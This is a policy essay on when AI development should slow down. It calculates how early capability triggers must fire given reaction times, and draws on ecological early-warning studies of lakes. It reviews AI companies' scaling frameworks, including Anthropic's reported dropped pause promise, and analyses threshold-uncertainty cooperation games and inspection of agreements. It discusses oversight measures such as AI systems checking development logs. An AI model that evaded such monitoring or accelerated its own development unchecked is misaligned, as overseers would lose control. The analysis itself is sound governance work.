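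The trigger therefore has to be about a tenth of the feared level. If that level were a horizon of one working month (167 hours), restraint would have to begin at about 17 hours, and public models have already reached 27 hours. If it were one working year (about 2,000 hours), the trigger would be about 200 hours, which public models should reach in about ten months.

A company can stop a training run in an afternoon, so a year may overestimate its reaction time, but a government that has yet to pass a law will need longer than a year. If reacting takes three years, the horizon doubles ten times in the meantime, so the trigger would have to be set at about a thousandth of the feared level. For a feared level of 2,000 hours, the trigger would be about two hours, which was roughly GPT-5's horizon.

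Deciding in advance what will happen at the trigger removes one of the steps. In the table, this would shorten the reaction by three months and raise the trigger from a tenth of the feared level to nearly a fifth. People who want AI to advance as far as is safe therefore have a good reason to prepare for a slowdown, because each month they cut from the reaction lets them keep going for another month.

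All of this assumes a steady pace. If AI speeds up its own development, so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon grows about 14-fold in the year instead of tenfold.

### When the feared level is uncertain

Uncertainty about which horizon is dangerous lowers the trigger further. Suppose the best guess is 2,000 hours, and people will accept a 5% chance that the slowdown takes effect too late. They then have to start from the horizon that has only a 5% chance of being dangerous, instead of 2,000 hours, and divide that by ten.

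| 90% range for the dangerous horizon | Horizon with a 5% chance of being dangerous | Trigger | When public models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2,000 hours | – | 198 hours | In about 10 months |
| 667 to 6,000 hours | 667 hours | 66 hours | In about 5 months |
| 200 to 20,000 hours | 200 hours | 20 hours | Already passed |

A low trigger slows progress too early if the danger is far away. For example, if people use the 20-hour trigger and the dangerous horizon is 2,000 hours, the slowdown takes effect at about 200 hours, and they give up a year of progress that would have been safe.

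Research that narrowed the estimated range for the dangerous level from a factor of ten either way to a factor of three would let AI advance for about six months longer at the same 5% risk. That extra time is a fair measure of what the research is worth, but it isn't guaranteed, since researchers might find that the dangerous level is lower than people thought.

### Lakes that managers could and couldn't save

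Ecologists have studied how late people can act on a warning. In 2009 Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock modelled a lake in which large fish eat small fish, and the small fish eat the young of the large ones. The lake can settle into a state dominated by either kind. Anglers can tip it into the small-fish state by catching too many large fish, and property owners can do the same by developing the shoreline, which removes the fallen trees where young fish hide.

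Managers have much less time to act when the cause is shoreline development than when it is angling. Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that managers could still prevent a permanent change by cutting the catch ten years into a shift caused by angling, but had to start restoring the habitat at least 45 years before a shift caused by shoreline development began.

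*Turning back from the brink* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2010) reports that the early-warning signals in the model rose sharply only once the shift was under way. Managers who acted very quickly could still use them to save the lake from anglers, but they came decades too late for the lake with a bare shoreline. Biggs and her colleagues suggest that researchers look for the level of an indicator at which managers should act, instead of just detecting that the indicator has changed.

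Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, are less optimistic even about fast action. In their model, phosphorus enters a lake either from an industrial pipe or from farm soil. When they cut the source to zero after the lake had tipped, the lake with the pipe recovered fairly quickly, but the farm soil kept leaking phosphorus long after the farmers stopped adding any. Managers who could act rapidly and intensively still needed at least 20 years' warning to keep the chance of tipping below 5%, and the warning needed grew exponentially as the intervention took longer.

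In the Biggs model, fast action can wait until the shift has begun, but in the Contamin and Ellison model it has to start two decades earlier, so neither result is a safe guide to another system. In both models, the time people need depends on how fast they can reduce the cause.

In *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), Michael Pace and his colleagues tested the whole sequence, from warning to recovery, on three lakes. They slowly added nutrients to one lake, enriched a second continuously, and left the third alone. When signals such as variance and autocorrelation in the first lake exceeded boundaries set in advance, they stopped adding nutrients to it. Its algal pigments, oxygen saturation and acidity soon resembled those of the untouched lake, while a large bloom spread in the continuously enriched lake.

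The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom, according to UVA Today's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*. That was enough time because the researchers controlled the nutrients and had already agreed to stop adding them. They had no farmers to persuade and nothing to gain by continuing. Pace, one of the researchers, says it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start to prevent blooms.

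Warning times were much shorter in other lakes. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) describes six whole-lake experiments, five of which ended in a bloom. In the published version, *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments*, the warnings came between 1 and 57 days before the blooms. With one day's warning, a manager might only have time to tell people not to swim.

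A company can halt an AI training run as easily as a factory can close a pipe. But published methods, chips already sold and models that thousands of people have downloaded keep having effects after everyone stops adding to them, like the phosphorus in the soil. A warning about the next training run can therefore be useful even if it comes fairly late, but a warning about what people could do with a downloadable model has to come before the company releases it.

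### What the companies' triggers commit them to

Several AI companies' safety frameworks contain their own triggers. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

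The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy included a margin for reaction time. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). It aimed to set its warning tests about sixfold below the dangerous level, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, it lasts about five. A margin that was large enough when the company wrote the policy can become too small if progress speeds up.

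OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version defines critical capability levels and relies on early-warning tests to show when a model is nearing one.

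Under all of these frameworks, the normal response to a trigger is to add safeguards. The company slows down only if the safeguards aren't ready.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model passes the self-improvement threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as passed if AI capabilities advance at double the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and even greater acceleration seems likely. Anthropic defines double the rate as two years' normal progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

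This trigger is much more precise than most, but the measurements are not precise enough to apply it. METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and a doubled rate falls in the middle of it. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the company has passed the trigger, and wording the trigger better wouldn't change that.

Anthropic's plans at this level also differ from a slowdown. The company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems, systematically check its models' behaviour, and get outside review of its risk reports. These measures could make a dangerous system easier to notice and harder to steal, but they don't give anyone more time before the next one.

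### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. A board member wrote that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

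Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons more fully, starting with measurement. It had expected to know when a model passed a level. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. At the current pace, time horizons more than triple during a six-month trial.

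Anthropic also found that governments were moving slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. For example, it cites a RAND report that judged security against the most capable states to be "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

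Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Critics think the change shows that such promises are worth little. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some now doubt that any laboratory's commitments mean much, and many expect Anthropic to make an effort only where it doesn't seriously interfere with its business plans. In a second post on the new policy, he adds that people had relied on the old promises in making important decisions.

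Ambiguous measurements are less of an obstacle to slowing down than rivals are. A company that can't tell whether a model has passed a level can still act as if it has. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, a precaution it could manage. But by Anthropic's own account, the ambiguity weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act too.

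The argument about rivals is better, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic promised to stop. It also depends on how much more dangerous the rivals are and how likely they are to take the lead. Anthropic may be right about both, but the critics have a strong point that outsiders now have less reason to rely on such promises. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before reaching that point. A test loses its value if the company ignores too many of its alarms, so anyone who expects a company to rewrite its rules when a test is close to raising an alarm should put less value on its tests.

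Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a conditional one. It sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do at each level, and commits to following these recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. If several companies made such promises, they could all slow down without any falling behind, but they would first have to agree on where the danger begins.

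### Why rivals need to know the threshold precisely

A dangerous threshold can make cooperation easier, because anyone who breaks the agreement may bring the disaster on themselves. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with groups of ten people. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each player. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Players could make non-binding pledges before they contributed.

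Most groups reached the threshold when the players knew it was 150 chips, but cooperation collapsed when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

Uncertainty about the threshold can make it profitable for a player to hold back. Suppose all ten players contribute 15 chips each and the threshold is known to be 150. A player who holds back one chip saves €1 but loses more than €15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That costs her 15 cents on average, plus the 5 cents she would have earned by contributing the chip, so she is 80 cents better off. The group as a whole loses €2 to save €1, but every player has the same incentive.

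Better measurement helps only if it narrows the range of possible thresholds far enough. With a range of 50 chips instead of 100, holding back a chip costs the player 35 cents, and she is still better off holding it back. Paying becomes worthwhile only when the range shrinks to about 16 chips. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg repeated the experiment with several narrower ranges and found a similar dividing line. Groups almost always crossed the threshold when the range was wider than this, but often avoided crossing it when the range was narrower.

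Scientists could therefore halve the uncertainty about a threshold without changing anyone's behaviour, then halve it a few more times and change behaviour a lot. For AI, a range from a tenth of the best guess to ten times the best guess is probably still too wide to change what anyone does.

If the players stood to lose €95 instead of €15, however, paying would be worthwhile even with the full range of 100 chips. Similarly, a laboratory that expected to lose everything in a catastrophe might hold back without knowing the threshold precisely, but only if its rivals also believed the loss was real. The players in the experiment all knew the payoffs, whereas the heads of the AI companies disagree about whether there is much danger.

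In Diekert's repeated game, players who don't know the threshold can still agree to stay at a level they know is safe. Diekert notes that Barrett's theory, in which countries can usually sustain an agreement when they know the threshold but not when they don't, covers only a single decision. The 2023 open letter similarly proposed GPT-4 as the limit, but a recent AI system has not been in use long enough to be known to be safe. Talking also helps. Diekert describes another experiment in which players failed to settle on the cautious outcome, and he suspects that they may not have been able to communicate.

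### What rivals would have to check

Each laboratory in an agreement would want to know whether the others were holding back. In the experiment, the players could check this by counting the chips. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power, since large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors could count the machines in them.

Inspectors would need to see what companies' machines were doing, not just count them, because the same machines can serve customers or train a stronger model. They would also have to test the best unreleased models, since a company could improve its algorithms without using more computing power. Rivals would need to know that everyone's tests were equally demanding. Anthropic points out that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate.

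Companies won't want to show their rivals much of this, so an auditor they all trust would have to examine it for them. So much of the evidence is redacted from METR's report on Anthropic that a rival would have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

Inspections must also be frequent, because a laboratory that secretly returned to full speed the day after an inspection could raise its time horizon by about 20% in a month, 80% in three months and tenfold in a year. If inspectors came every three months and the other parties needed three more months to respond, the agreed limit would have to be less than a third of the feared level.

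Frequent inspections produce false accusations. Suppose inspectors check five laboratories every month, and each check has a 2% chance of wrongly suggesting cheating. The chance of at least one false accusation in a year is then 70%. If the other laboratories resumed at full speed after the first accusation, the agreement would probably not survive its first year even if nobody cheated. The laboratories would need time to confirm a suspicion before any of them resumed, and they would have to lower the limit to allow for that delay.
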